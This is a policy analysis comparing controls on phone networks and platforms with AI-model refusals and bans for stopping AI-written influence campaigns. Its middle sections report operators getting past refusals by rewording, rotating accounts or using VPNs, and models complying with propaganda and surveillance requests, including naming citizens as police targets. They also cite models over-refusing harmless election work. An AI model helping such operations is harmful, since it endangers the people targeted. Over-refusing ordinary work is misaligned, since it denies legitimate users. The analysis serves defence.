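# Limiting AI-Generated Mass Messaging Through Phone Networks and Platforms Instead of AI Models

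## How mass messages reach people and where they can be stopped

Mass messaging means sending one message, or many versions of it, to large numbers of people by phone call, text or social media post. Shops, charities, political campaigns, governments and criminals all do it. Until recently, running a large campaign in several languages meant paying people to write it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how far AI models will help with state propaganda, describes the cost and speed of human writing as the historical limit on such work. Current models write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at almost no extra cost per post.

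The sender of an AI-written message still has to deliver it through a phone company, text gateway, social platform or messaging app. A regulator or company that wants to limit AI-written campaigns can therefore restrict the writing or the sending, and needs to know which works better.

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what many people believe or do, often with the true sender hidden. The model layer consists of the controls that AI companies apply where the content originates, mainly account bans and refusals, in which a model declines to produce what a user asks for. Open-weight models are harder to control this way because anyone can download and run them without the maker's supervision, so the maker has no account to ban. The distribution layer consists of the controls that carriers, gateways, platforms and apps apply where they deliver messages. The case for working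 at this layer rests on chokepoints, which are steps that most senders must pass through and cannot easily replace. If delivery has better chokepoints than writing does, controls on delivery should achieve more.

### Four stages of an AI-written campaign

The layered view comes from researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, borrowed the military idea of a kill chain, a list of steps that an attacker must complete and that a defender can break at any point. A propagandist who uses a language model needs four things, and each one gives defenders a stage at which to act:

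1. Model construction: someone must build a model that writes realistic text. Developers could make its output easier to detect, or governments could restrict access to AI chips.
2. Model access: the propagandist must be able to use the model reliably. AI companies could vet users, limit how much each one generates or refuse certain requests.
3. Content dissemination: the propagandist needs a way to distribute the text. Platforms could demand proof that a real person is behind an account.
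4. Belief formation: the text must reach people whom it can influence. Schools and other institutions could teach them to judge sources.

The first two stages make up the model layer and the third is the distribution layer. The fourth belongs to the audience.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and colleagues judged each measure by whether it was technically possible, whether the people in charge had the power and the incentive to adopt it, what harm it might do, and how much it would reduce the threat. Access restrictions did poorly on incentives, because every AI company has commercial reasons to avoid burdensome checks, and propagandists can move to the laxest provider or to a public model that is good enough. The paper still saw some value in restrictions, since shutting hostile users out of the best restricted model puts them at a disadvantage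 as long as that model is well ahead of the best public one. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) tried to estimate that loss in money. Covert operators also have a reason to avoid monitored services, according to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), because a company that runs the model for them can expose them or cut them off.

Goldstein and colleagues thought that, at the dissemination stage, the measures most likely to slow AI-written propaganda may be the ones that would work against any propaganda. This matters for choosing the layer at which to intervene, because a carrier can block a million unlawful calls without knowing whether a machine wrote the script.

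The paper calls its analysis speculative and does not conclude that dissemination is the best place to act. It endorses no particular measure and predicts that defenders will need several at once. It dates from early 2023 and lists a leading model that is free to anyone and easy to use as a future development, but people have had such models for years now. The paper also focuses on online text. Its example measures for dissemination involve social platforms, public comment systems and labels recording where content came from, but not phone companies, so applying the framework to calls and texts extends it.

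### A robocall

A robocall is a phone call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. The caller buys service from an originating provider, the phone company that puts the call onto the network. One or more intermediate providers carry it onward. If the call comes from abroad, the first US company to receive it is the gateway provider. The recipient's carrier, the terminating provider, then rings the phone.

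The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, has attached duties to nearly every one of these steps. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new certifications before they get direct access to US phone numbers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for tightening the system, describes the other duties. The originating provider must know its customers and keep illegal callers off its network. It is best placed to see who is paying, which numbers they use and how many calls they make. It also signs the call, attaching its own name, the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The signature travels with the call to the terminating provider, which checks it and can use the result to decide whether to block or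 label the call.

Intermediate providers, the companies in the middle of a call's path, have less information. Each knows the upstream provider that handed it the call and must take reasonable steps to ensure that this provider is not sending it illegal calls in bulk. It may accept calls only from companies that have filed a plan in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. In 2025 the FCC also required every US-based company along the path to block calls that show a number on a do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that no genuine call should come from.

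These companies are the chokepoint because there are far fewer of them than there are customers. As of April 2026 the database held filings from 10,872 voice providers, while Americans had about 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024. The FCC argues that this difference makes close vetting of providers more practical than equally close vetting of customers. It also concedes that every measure depends on phone companies doing their part, and that some of them earn money from the traffic they are supposed to stop.

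A carrier normally cannot use a call's content, because it decides whether to connect or label the call before the recipient answers and the recording plays. At that point it cannot tell a cloned voice from a human one, so call controls work the same way however good AI speech has become. But they can distinguish a school closure notice from a false message about voting only by who is calling and how.

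### A bulk text

Texts pass through a different set of companies, described in *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2023), a voluntary code from CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association. An organisation usually starts with a text gateway, a company whose software lets customers send texts from a computer program. The code calls this company a cloud-based provider. A connection aggregator may link that traffic to several mobile carriers, and a hub company may pass it between networks. The recipient's carrier delivers the text to the handset.

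Carriers can see much more of a text than of a call. An ordinary text crosses their systems in readable form, so they can examine its wording and links. Registration tells them who is sending in bulk and for what purpose, and *Beyond TCPA Compliance* (Ricci, 2026) advises companies that the success of a texting programme depends on getting through that registration and vetting. In *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, Leggin (2025) told Congress on CTIA's behalf that senders rarely fake their numbers on texts, because the technology requires valid originating information. She added that the common-carrier rules that restricted carriers from blocking calls do not apply to texts. Leggin was speaking for the industry and arguing for light regulation, but the technical differences she describes are real.

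Carriers also look at the pattern of sending. CTIA's code gives rough figures for what a private person does:

| Sign | Typical private use |
|---|---|
| Speed | 15 to 60 messages a minute |
| Volume | Up to 1,000 messages a day |
| Recipients | Up to 100 numbers per message |
| Balance | About one message received for each one sent |
| Repetition | Up to 25 repeated messages |

An AI model that words every text differently weakens the test for repetition but does not change the daily volume. The balance test is also less reliable than it looks. CTIA notes that organisations increasingly use conversational tools whose traffic can fall within the figures for private use. CTIA still classes these senders as organisations, because the category depends on who is sending.

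The last point of control is the recipient's carrier. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the carrier must block all texts from a number once the FCC notifies it that the number is sending illegal ones. A companion proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would extend this duty to the originating provider, the first US company on the text's path. The FCC's 2023 text-blocking order applies only to SMS and MMS, the traditional formats, so a sender can avoid it by switching to iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard for phone messaging.

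### A social post

A social media post stays mostly within one company's systems. Someone opens an account and publishes the post. The platform stores it, a ranking system determines whose feeds will show it, and readers see it and perhaps share it. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns on an artificial social network, models the process the same way. Operators can publish whatever they like, but feeds and discovery tools determine what becomes visible. A platform can therefore leave a post up and show it to almost nobody. Phone carriers have no equivalent, since they either connect a call or don't, although a "scam likely" label comes close.

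The platform sees the content, the account's history, the timing of posts and the links between accounts, but has difficulty working out which accounts belong together. In the campaigns that *IO Factory* describes, each account may look ordinary while a single system coordinates all of them, and some accounts may belong to real people repeating centrally written material. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) predicts that attempts to recognise AI text by its wording will fail. It proposes looking for unusual reply times, odd clusters in the network and accounts that post in step, but does not report how well these methods work.

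Platforms already suspend accounts in bulk. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to alleged operations from Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). But a post can spread widely before its account is suspended. On October 20, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A cap on posts per account would not have stopped it, because the account needed only one post. By the next morning,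 Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim to people who asked about it, and those answers do not pass through a carrier or a social feed.

### What AI changes for the controller

A control can use a message's content, its sender's identity, the path it took or the volume of traffic. The three routes differ in which of these the controller can see.

| | Robocall | Bulk text | Social post |
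|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Not before the recipient answers | Yes, for ordinary texts | Yes, for public posts |
| Sender identity | Best known to the originating provider; others get a number and a signature | Registration record and sending number | Account details, possibly false |
| Volume | Each company sees its own traffic | Speed, totals and repetition | Posting rate, and timing across accounts |
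| Route | Each company knows its upstream provider | Gateway, aggregator or hub | Mostly within one platform |

AI most undermines the first row, wording, because it can produce endless variations on a message. It also threatens the second. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, points out that the same tools fabricate documents, voices and convincing online personas, which makes the evidence companies use to check new customers less reliable. Volume and route are harder to disguise with better writing, because reaching a million phones still takes a million calls, and each must enter the network somewhere. As models improve, controls based on volume and route should hold up best, and filters that read the wording should hold up worst.

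### Scams, marketing and influence campaigns

Most of what we know about how well call and text controls work comes from efforts to stop scams. The FCC's 2026 proposals concern illegal and fraudulent calls. CTIA's definition of unwanted messages begins with commercial spam and phishing, the use of deception to obtain private information. Leggin told Congress that carriers had blocked more than 55 billion scam and spam texts in 2024.

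Scammers want money or personal data, while marketers want sales and normally want customers to know who is selling. People running influence campaigns want to change what others think or do, or sometimes only to distract them from something else. Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence an audience's opinions, whether or not the message is true and whoever is behind it. Influence campaigns are a broader category because they can also be open. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. The Indian creators mostly set out to persuade rather than deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. A check designed to expose hidden senders would therefore catch little of their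 work.

Scams and political messages move through phone networks in much the same way. A robocall enters the network through an originating provider whatever its content, and a carrier counts texts the same way whether they advertise pills or slander a candidate. Evidence that carriers can identify a hidden caller, or cut off the company serving that caller, should therefore apply to both.

A scammer has to earn more than the messages cost, but a government-funded campaign does not, so financial pressure may not stop it. The phone company that carries its messages still has to make a profit, which is one reason to put the pressure on providers. The FCC expects its proposals to work partly by making illegal traffic less profitable for the companies that carry it.

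Carriers would also have less evidence to act on when a text is meant to persuade people rather than defraud them. They rely on people to forward suspicious texts to 7726 or press "Report Junk", and they investigate the links in the reported texts. Someone who has lost money has a reason to report it, but someone persuaded by a misleading text may never realise they were misled. A message meant to keep people away from the polls also doesn't need a link or a number to call back. Some campaigns are too small to be detected by volume checks. Goldstein and colleagues cite Iranian agents who joined small Israeli WhatsApp and Telegram groups to spread divisive material.

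The rules are an awkward fit for influence campaigns. CTIA classes political campaigns with businesses and expects both to get consent before texting. An unsolicited political text can therefore count as unwanted even if it is entirely true and lawful, while a false text sent to people who signed up meets the consent requirement.

The results of influence campaigns are also harder to measure than those of scams. To justify its 2023 order, the FCC cited a source that put consumer losses from scam texts at $231 million in the first three quarters of 2022, compared with $86 million in all of 2020. Influence campaigns have no comparable figure. Researchers usually count clicks and shares instead, which Goldstein and colleagues consider a poor measure of changes in opinions or votes.

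## How to measure whether a delivery control works

Someone judging a delivery control can start with five measures of what happens to the messages, because it is much easier to tell whether a message arrived than whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Messages the control checks, divided by all messages on that route |
| Block rate | Unwanted messages stopped, divided by unwanted messages attempted |
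| False-block rate | Wanted messages stopped, divided by wanted messages sent |
| Cost per delivered message | What the sender spends, divided by the messages that arrive |
| Displacement | Unwanted messages that reappear on other routes, divided by those removed from the controlled route |

Coverage limits how much a control can block. A filter that checks 80% of unwanted texts and stops half of those has a block rate of 40%. But high coverage by itself doesn't show that a control works. In *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) found that about 60% of the unwanted calls they recorded in November 2021 carried a caller-ID signature. By May 2024 about 80% did, and most of those signatures had the highest grade. A regulator who looked only at the share of signed calls would have mistaken robocallers' adaptation to the system for steady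 progress.

The false-block rate matters because wanted messages usually far outnumber unwanted ones. Suppose 10 texts in every 1,000 are scams, and a filter stops 30% of the scams and 1% of everything else. It would stop three scams and about ten wanted messages.

### Why counts mislead

The US wireless industry reported blocking 55 billion texts in 2024, but that count doesn't show what share of unwanted texts carriers blocked. If senders attempted 60 billion unwanted texts, carriers stopped 92% of them and 5 billion got through. If senders attempted 200 billion, carriers stopped 28% and 145 billion got through. Carriers don't know the number of attempts because they can't count the unwanted texts they failed to recognise.

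The count of blocked messages can also rise because senders respond to blocking by sending more spam. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that email content filters pushed spammers to vary every message and send even more of them.

Complaints have a different weakness, since they depend on people noticing a message and reporting it. Prasad and colleagues compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, with calls to a honeypot, which *Robocalls* (2026) describes as a group of phone numbers set up to answer unknown callers. Calls to the honeypot fell by 25% to 50% over five years, while daily complaints showed almost no trend. The two sources also recorded mostly different callers, with only about 4% of the numbers in the complaints having also called the honeypot.

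National totals can conflict with honeypot data. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) judged caller-ID signing less effective than expected, partly because US robocalls reached a record 5.5 billion in October 2022, after the signing requirement took effect. Neither that record nor the decline in honeypot calls can establish whether signing works, because neither shows how many calls there would have been without it. Prasad and colleagues say they cannot attribute the decline to any single factor, and *Robocalls* describes the decline as true only at the time.

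### Seeded tests

When the total number of attempted messages is unknown, testers can run a seeded test, in which they send a known set of messages to phones or inboxes they control and count how many arrive.

In *Commercial Anti-Smishing Tools and Their Comparative Effectiveness Against Modern Threats*, Timko and Rahman (2023) tested bulk-texting services, mobile carriers and phone apps separately to see how much each contributed to blocking scam texts. Over three days in May 2022, they sent sets of 20 scam texts and 20 harmless ones. The carriers blocked 25% to 35% of the scam texts and none of the harmless ones. Most of the apps and bulk-texting services blocked nothing beyond what the carrier blocked. The two apps that caught the most scams also blocked 85% to 100% of the harmless texts, so they performed little better than an app that blocks everything.

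Twenty messages is a small sample. A carrier that wrongly blocked one good text in ten would still have a 12% chance of letting all 20 through. The scam texts had also all reached someone's phone before being reported, so carriers may do better against scam texts as a whole. Yet *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 review of the field, still relied on this test to compare blocking apps.

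The choice of test messages also affects the result. *Clues in Tweets* (2022) used 150 spam texts, half advertisements and half fraud, which lets a tester see whether a filter treats the two differently. The researchers translated the 67 non-English texts into English because some bulk-texting services may not support other languages. Their test can't show how well the filters work in those languages, which matters when a campaign uses AI to write in dozens of them.

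Testers should also avoid judging a control on the data its designers used to build it. Prasad and colleagues studied blocklists of callers' numbers drawn from two honeypots and from consumer complaints. A list made from one honeypot's calls could stop 43% to 55% of the calls to that same honeypot. When they applied a list from one source to calls recorded by another, the figure dropped to 10% to 21%. All these figures are upper limits, because they hold only if the list already contained the caller's number when the call came in.

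A few dozen test messages from a clean account will not trigger controls that look for high volume or a sender's bad record. Kanich and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own test inboxes to the delivery lists of a real spam operation. The emails came from the spammers' machines at their usual rate. About one in 15,000 of the pharmacy advertisements sent to these test accounts reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. The researchers warned against ranking the services based on one short campaign.

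### Staggered rollouts and displacement

A seeded test shows what a filter stops today, but not how senders respond over the following months. To measure that response, a regulator or company can introduce the control in stages, choosing at random which carriers, regions or groups of users get it first. Those still waiting show what would have happened without it. If attempts rise everywhere for an unrelated reason, such as an election, the increase affects both groups and the comparison remains fair.

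Choosing at random which phone companies adopt a control first makes it easier to tell whether the control works. The US call-signing rules made exceptions for smaller companies and allowed extensions, so companies adopted signing at different times, but not at random. Small companies differ from large ones in their customers and equipment, so a difference in robocalls between them could come from those factors rather than from signing.

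Even a random rollout can mislead if senders switch to another route, which is called displacement. Suppose carriers A and B each deliver 100 scam texts a day, and A installs a new filter. A's total falls to 60, but B's rises to 130 because some senders switch to B's customers. A now delivers 54% fewer scam texts than B, but the combined total has fallen only 5%, from 200 to 190. Displacement is 75%, because 30 of the 40 texts that A eliminated reappeared at B.

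Senders may respond to a control by switching routes, so evaluators need to count unwanted messages on every route senders might use, including apps outside the phone network. If senders target people by region, it also helps to start the control in whole regions rather than for scattered users. Evaluators will still miss some displacement, especially into private chats.

### Cost per delivered message

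Blocking, account closures and refusals by AI models all raise a sender's costs, so their effects can be compared in money. Let *g* be the cost of writing one message, *c* the cost of sending it, and *p* the price of the phone number or account that sends it. Let *k* be the number of messages that phone number or account sends before it is cut off, and *b* the share of messages that the control blocks.

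Each attempt costs *g* + *c*, plus a share of the identity's price. An identity that costs *p* and lasts for *k* messages adds *p/k* to each one. Only a share 1 − *b* of the attempts arrive, so the sender has to make 1/(1 − *b*) attempts for every delivery. This gives:

cost per delivered message = (*g* + *c* + *p/k*) / (1 − *b*)

In an invented example, writing a message costs a tenth of a cent, sending it costs one cent, and a $10 phone number lasts for 1,000 messages.

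| Situation | Cost per delivered message |
|---|---|
| No blocking | $0.021 |
| Half of messages blocked | $0.042 |
| 90% blocked | $0.21 |
| Half blocked, number lasts for 100 messages | $0.222 |
| Half blocked, writing cost doubled | $0.044 |

The sender's cost per delivered message rises more steeply as the share of messages blocked approaches 100%. Raising that share from zero to 50% doubles the cost, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. At the 25% to 35% that Timko and Rahman measured, the cost in this example would rise only from 2.1 cents to around 3 cents.

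Cutting off phone numbers sooner can raise the cost of each delivered message as much as a very good filter can. If half the messages are blocked, cutting off a number after 100 messages instead of 1,000 makes each delivered message about five times as expensive. This works only if replacements cost money, and a fake social media account can cost much less than $10.

Doubling the cost of writing raises the total by only about 5%, because writing was such a small part of it. But if refusals forced the sender to pay a person $1 to write each message, each delivery would cost $2.04 with half the messages blocked, more than in any row of the table. That would happen only if every model good enough for the job refused. Even then, a sender could spread the $1 across thousands of people by sending them all the same text.

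The cost per message no longer matters if a campaign depends on an AI model that the sender cannot replace, because a refusal then stops the whole campaign. Live conversations with thousands of people in their own languages might be an example, though the sender could switch to an open-weight model if one can hold those conversations.

The formula also treats *b* and *k* as independent, although a sender may keep a number working longer by sending more slowly. It covers only one route at a time. If a control raises the cost of a text to 21 cents but delivery through an app costs five cents, the sender can switch to the app and pay five.

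### Two studies of email spam

Researchers first measured these costs in detail for email. To find out how often spam leads to a sale, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' instructions. They ran eight of the machines that relayed those instructions and changed the links in some of the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. They followed about 469 million emails across three campaigns.

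The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days in 2008, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these emails. About 23.8% reached a mail server. Blocklists and invalid addresses were among the reasons the rest did not. The emails produced 10,522 visits to the website and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The site returned an error at checkout, so the researchers assumed that these people would have completed their orders.

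The revenue was less than $8 per million emails, while hired spammers reportedly charged just under $80 per million. After deducting the pharmacy's share, the researchers calculated that hiring spammers would be profitable only at a twentieth of that price. They suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They argued that the margins were so thin that new defences might make such spam unprofitable. They strongly cautioned against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

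Their figures show why cutting off identities did not shut down Storm. Of the machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist. Machines that were added after the researchers first saw them get spamming orders were typically listed within about an hour and a half. But replacements were cheap. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) put the price of a hijacked computer at about 20 cents in Western countries and a cent or less in Asia. In the formula, *k* was small for many of these machines, but *p* was small too.

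Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers could not easily replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced the companies behind the websites, concentrating on medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. To find out who handled the money, they attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of these and completed payment on 56.

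In one study of spam, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but spammers could replace them quickly. One registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and earlier research had found that spammers worked around action by registrars. Arranging a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

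The banks were the only chokepoint. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks, but they did not test the proposal and could not say exactly how much replacing a bank would cost.

### Campaigns that sell nothing

Blocking card payments would not stop most influence campaigns, because they usually don't need a payment from the recipient. Fundraising texts are an exception. Kanich and colleagues mention a closer parallel to influence campaigns, emails that promote a company's shares so that the sender can sell at a higher price. The recipient buys nothing from the sender, and researchers estimated the profits from changes in share prices and trading. Influence campaigns don't allow a similar estimate because opinions have no market price.

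Raising the delivery cost also has a different effect when a campaign sells nothing. If the campaign has a fixed budget and no need to earn it back, doubling the cost halves the number of messages it can deliver but does not end the campaign. If readers then pass the messages on, the campaign reaches more people without paying for more deliveries.

The sender still has to pay someone for phone numbers, accounts or access to a text gateway. The questions Levchenko and colleagues asked about banks also apply to these suppliers: how many would accept such a customer, how much a replacement would cost, and how long it would take to find. The delay can matter more than the price. The researchers found no payment company that would open an account in less than five days. A pharmacy can wait that long and lose only a few sales, but a campaign that loses its supplier five days before an election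 may have no time to use another.

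## What refusals and account bans by AI companies prevent

An AI company can act when someone opens an account, when they type a request, when the model answers, or weeks later when an investigator reads the account's history. Each control stops some senders and only delays others, depending on how much effort they will put into evading it.

### The controls and the senders they stop

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. A policy alone stops only customers who intend to follow it or fear losing their account. Companies also refuse service to whole countries, which stops people who don't disguise their location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian operators who disguised theirs with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers.

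Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Refusals work best against someone who asks openly for something harmful and gives up when the model declines. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

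Classifiers are separate programs that score users' requests and the model's answers. They can block a request or pass it to a human reviewer. Since they can cover every account, they may catch a banned operator who returns under a new name with the same habits. They have less evidence of abuse when a new campaign's requests resemble normal marketing.

AI companies usually ban accounts after investigating many requests together. A ban stops a sender who can't easily get another account. Bans did little to stop one operator in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic expects this operator to try again and has built detectors based on how the operation works. A banned sender can also switch to another company's tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The operators had returned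 to OpenAI's models and were also using other companies' tools to make videos.

Voice-cloning services can ask for proof of consent, such as a recording of the speaker reading out a statement that the service supplies. This stops an impersonator who has only an existing recording of the victim. In 2025 Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio on six services. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only that the testers tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI took steps that made it harder. These services may have changed since, but a tick-box would not deter anyone planning another call like the fake Biden robocall of 2024. Even a strict consent check does not stop a campaign that can use any pleasant voice.

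### How often models refuse

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 2,200 requests that a disinformation campaign in the UK might make and 50 harmless requests about elections. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused the harmful requests also refused harmless ones, so their refusals would have obstructed legitimate election work too.

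*AI Propaganda factories with language models* tested a task closer to the daily work of a fake account. Four models small enough to run on a user's own computer each played eight political characters, from far left to far right. They replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The instructions forbade any mention of being an AI. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so the true refusal rate for such requests is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

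Those requests were mild, however. Each asked for a short political opinion in a given style, which many people want for honest reasons. The result shows that these models will argue under an invented identity, but not how they would respond to a request for a forged document or an invented crime.

Both tests count answers to single requests, but a determined user can reword a request and try again. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each rewording has an independent chance of success, the user has a 65% chance of at least one usable answer after ten attempts. One success may be enough, because the user can reuse the wording that worked. Anthropic found operators who reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

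Real cases from 2026 fit this pattern. Claude refused several requests from the builders of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and identified one document as material for political defamation. The builders negotiated milder wording and continued. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic acknowledges that in another Chinese case Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

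ChatGPT can also refuse one task but help the same customer with others. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), it refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on covert operations, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

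### What the companies' threat reports found

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence campaigns. It rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure.

| Campaign | Main uses of Claude | Category |
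|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | Four |
| French advertising agency, audiences on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company, aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting, software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| People supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
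| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | Three |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Fake stories for online videos | Three |
| Supporters of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people inside Iran | Two |
| One operator in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written UN testimony, files on politicians | Three |

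Most of this content drew little or no genuine engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to promote them, yet Anthropic saw few signs of real readers. The content reached the most people through state media that already had an audience, including FM and satellite radio and television.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 describe another nine cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* lists four, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* adds two groups of accounts that probably came from China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, but the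 website's articles came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The posts typically got few views, while the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The remaining two cases, from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October, reached further. Russian operatives working in Latin America claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of these events took place. A Polish news report about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI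 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted.

ChatGPT played a minor part in that success. The operatives mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They also ran a fake research centre, but Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of its output was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. If ChatGPT had refused every request, the operatives would have lost its help with some forged documents and a lot of paperwork.

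We can't tell from the reports what share of AI-assisted campaigns the companies catch. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, and no company can count the campaigns it missed. At least two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and one from OpenAI. The campaigns' low reach may be partly due to bans, since Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience.

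### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on the model to prevent misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. In their main example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output, and point to email scanners and lists of malicious links as the best protection against phishing.

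For influence campaigns, the full argument has four premises:

1. A request for deceptive content looks like a request for ordinary copywriting.
2. The sender's intent lies outside the prompt, so the model can't judge it.
3. A sender whom one company turns away can use an open-weight model.
4. Distribution is scarcer than text, so controls on distribution achieve more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first two in the essay. They say less about open-weight models, but they suggest that releasing a model openly may make little difference to safety if the defences have to be elsewhere. The claim about distribution appears in their other work. Daepp and colleagues group that work with explanations that treat quality, cost and distribution as the main limits on deepfakes.

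The Kenyan campaign is good evidence that deceptive requests can look ordinary. The operator asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that would read like spontaneous public comment, and used the same template to advertise retail brands, changing only the subject. Truthful material is even harder to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

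Other operators made little effort to sound innocent. The program that requested the Bangladeshi stories was called "fake_news_3.py", and an instruction file in the Emirati case described a coordinated operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. In such cases a model or classifier has evidence of the operator's intent, so the premise holds mainly for careful operators.

Most single requests don't reveal the user's intent, but an investigator may be able to learn more by reading hundreds of requests from one account. The Iranian operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude, and the Russians in Latin America exposed themselves partly by having ChatGPT write up their work. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that finding misuse afterwards was far easier than building safety into the model, because analysts have more requests to examine and can compare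 them with a campaign that has already appeared online. They also thought the threat of suspension or prosecution might deter some users. In 2024 they lacked reliable evidence that such monitoring worked, but the later threat reports supply some. Bans are therefore a better control than refusals against organised campaigns, although both operate at the model layer.

Senders who are refused or banned by an AI company can use open-weight models instead. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, the four small models kept to their assigned characters well, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 for style, tone and political stance. The assigned character affected the results more than the choice of model did, so a sender who lost access to one model could switch to another with little loss. The models' replies became more extreme when they answered a counter-argument. Between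 69% and 85% of these replies from far-left and far-right characters counted as strongly ideological, compared with 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post.

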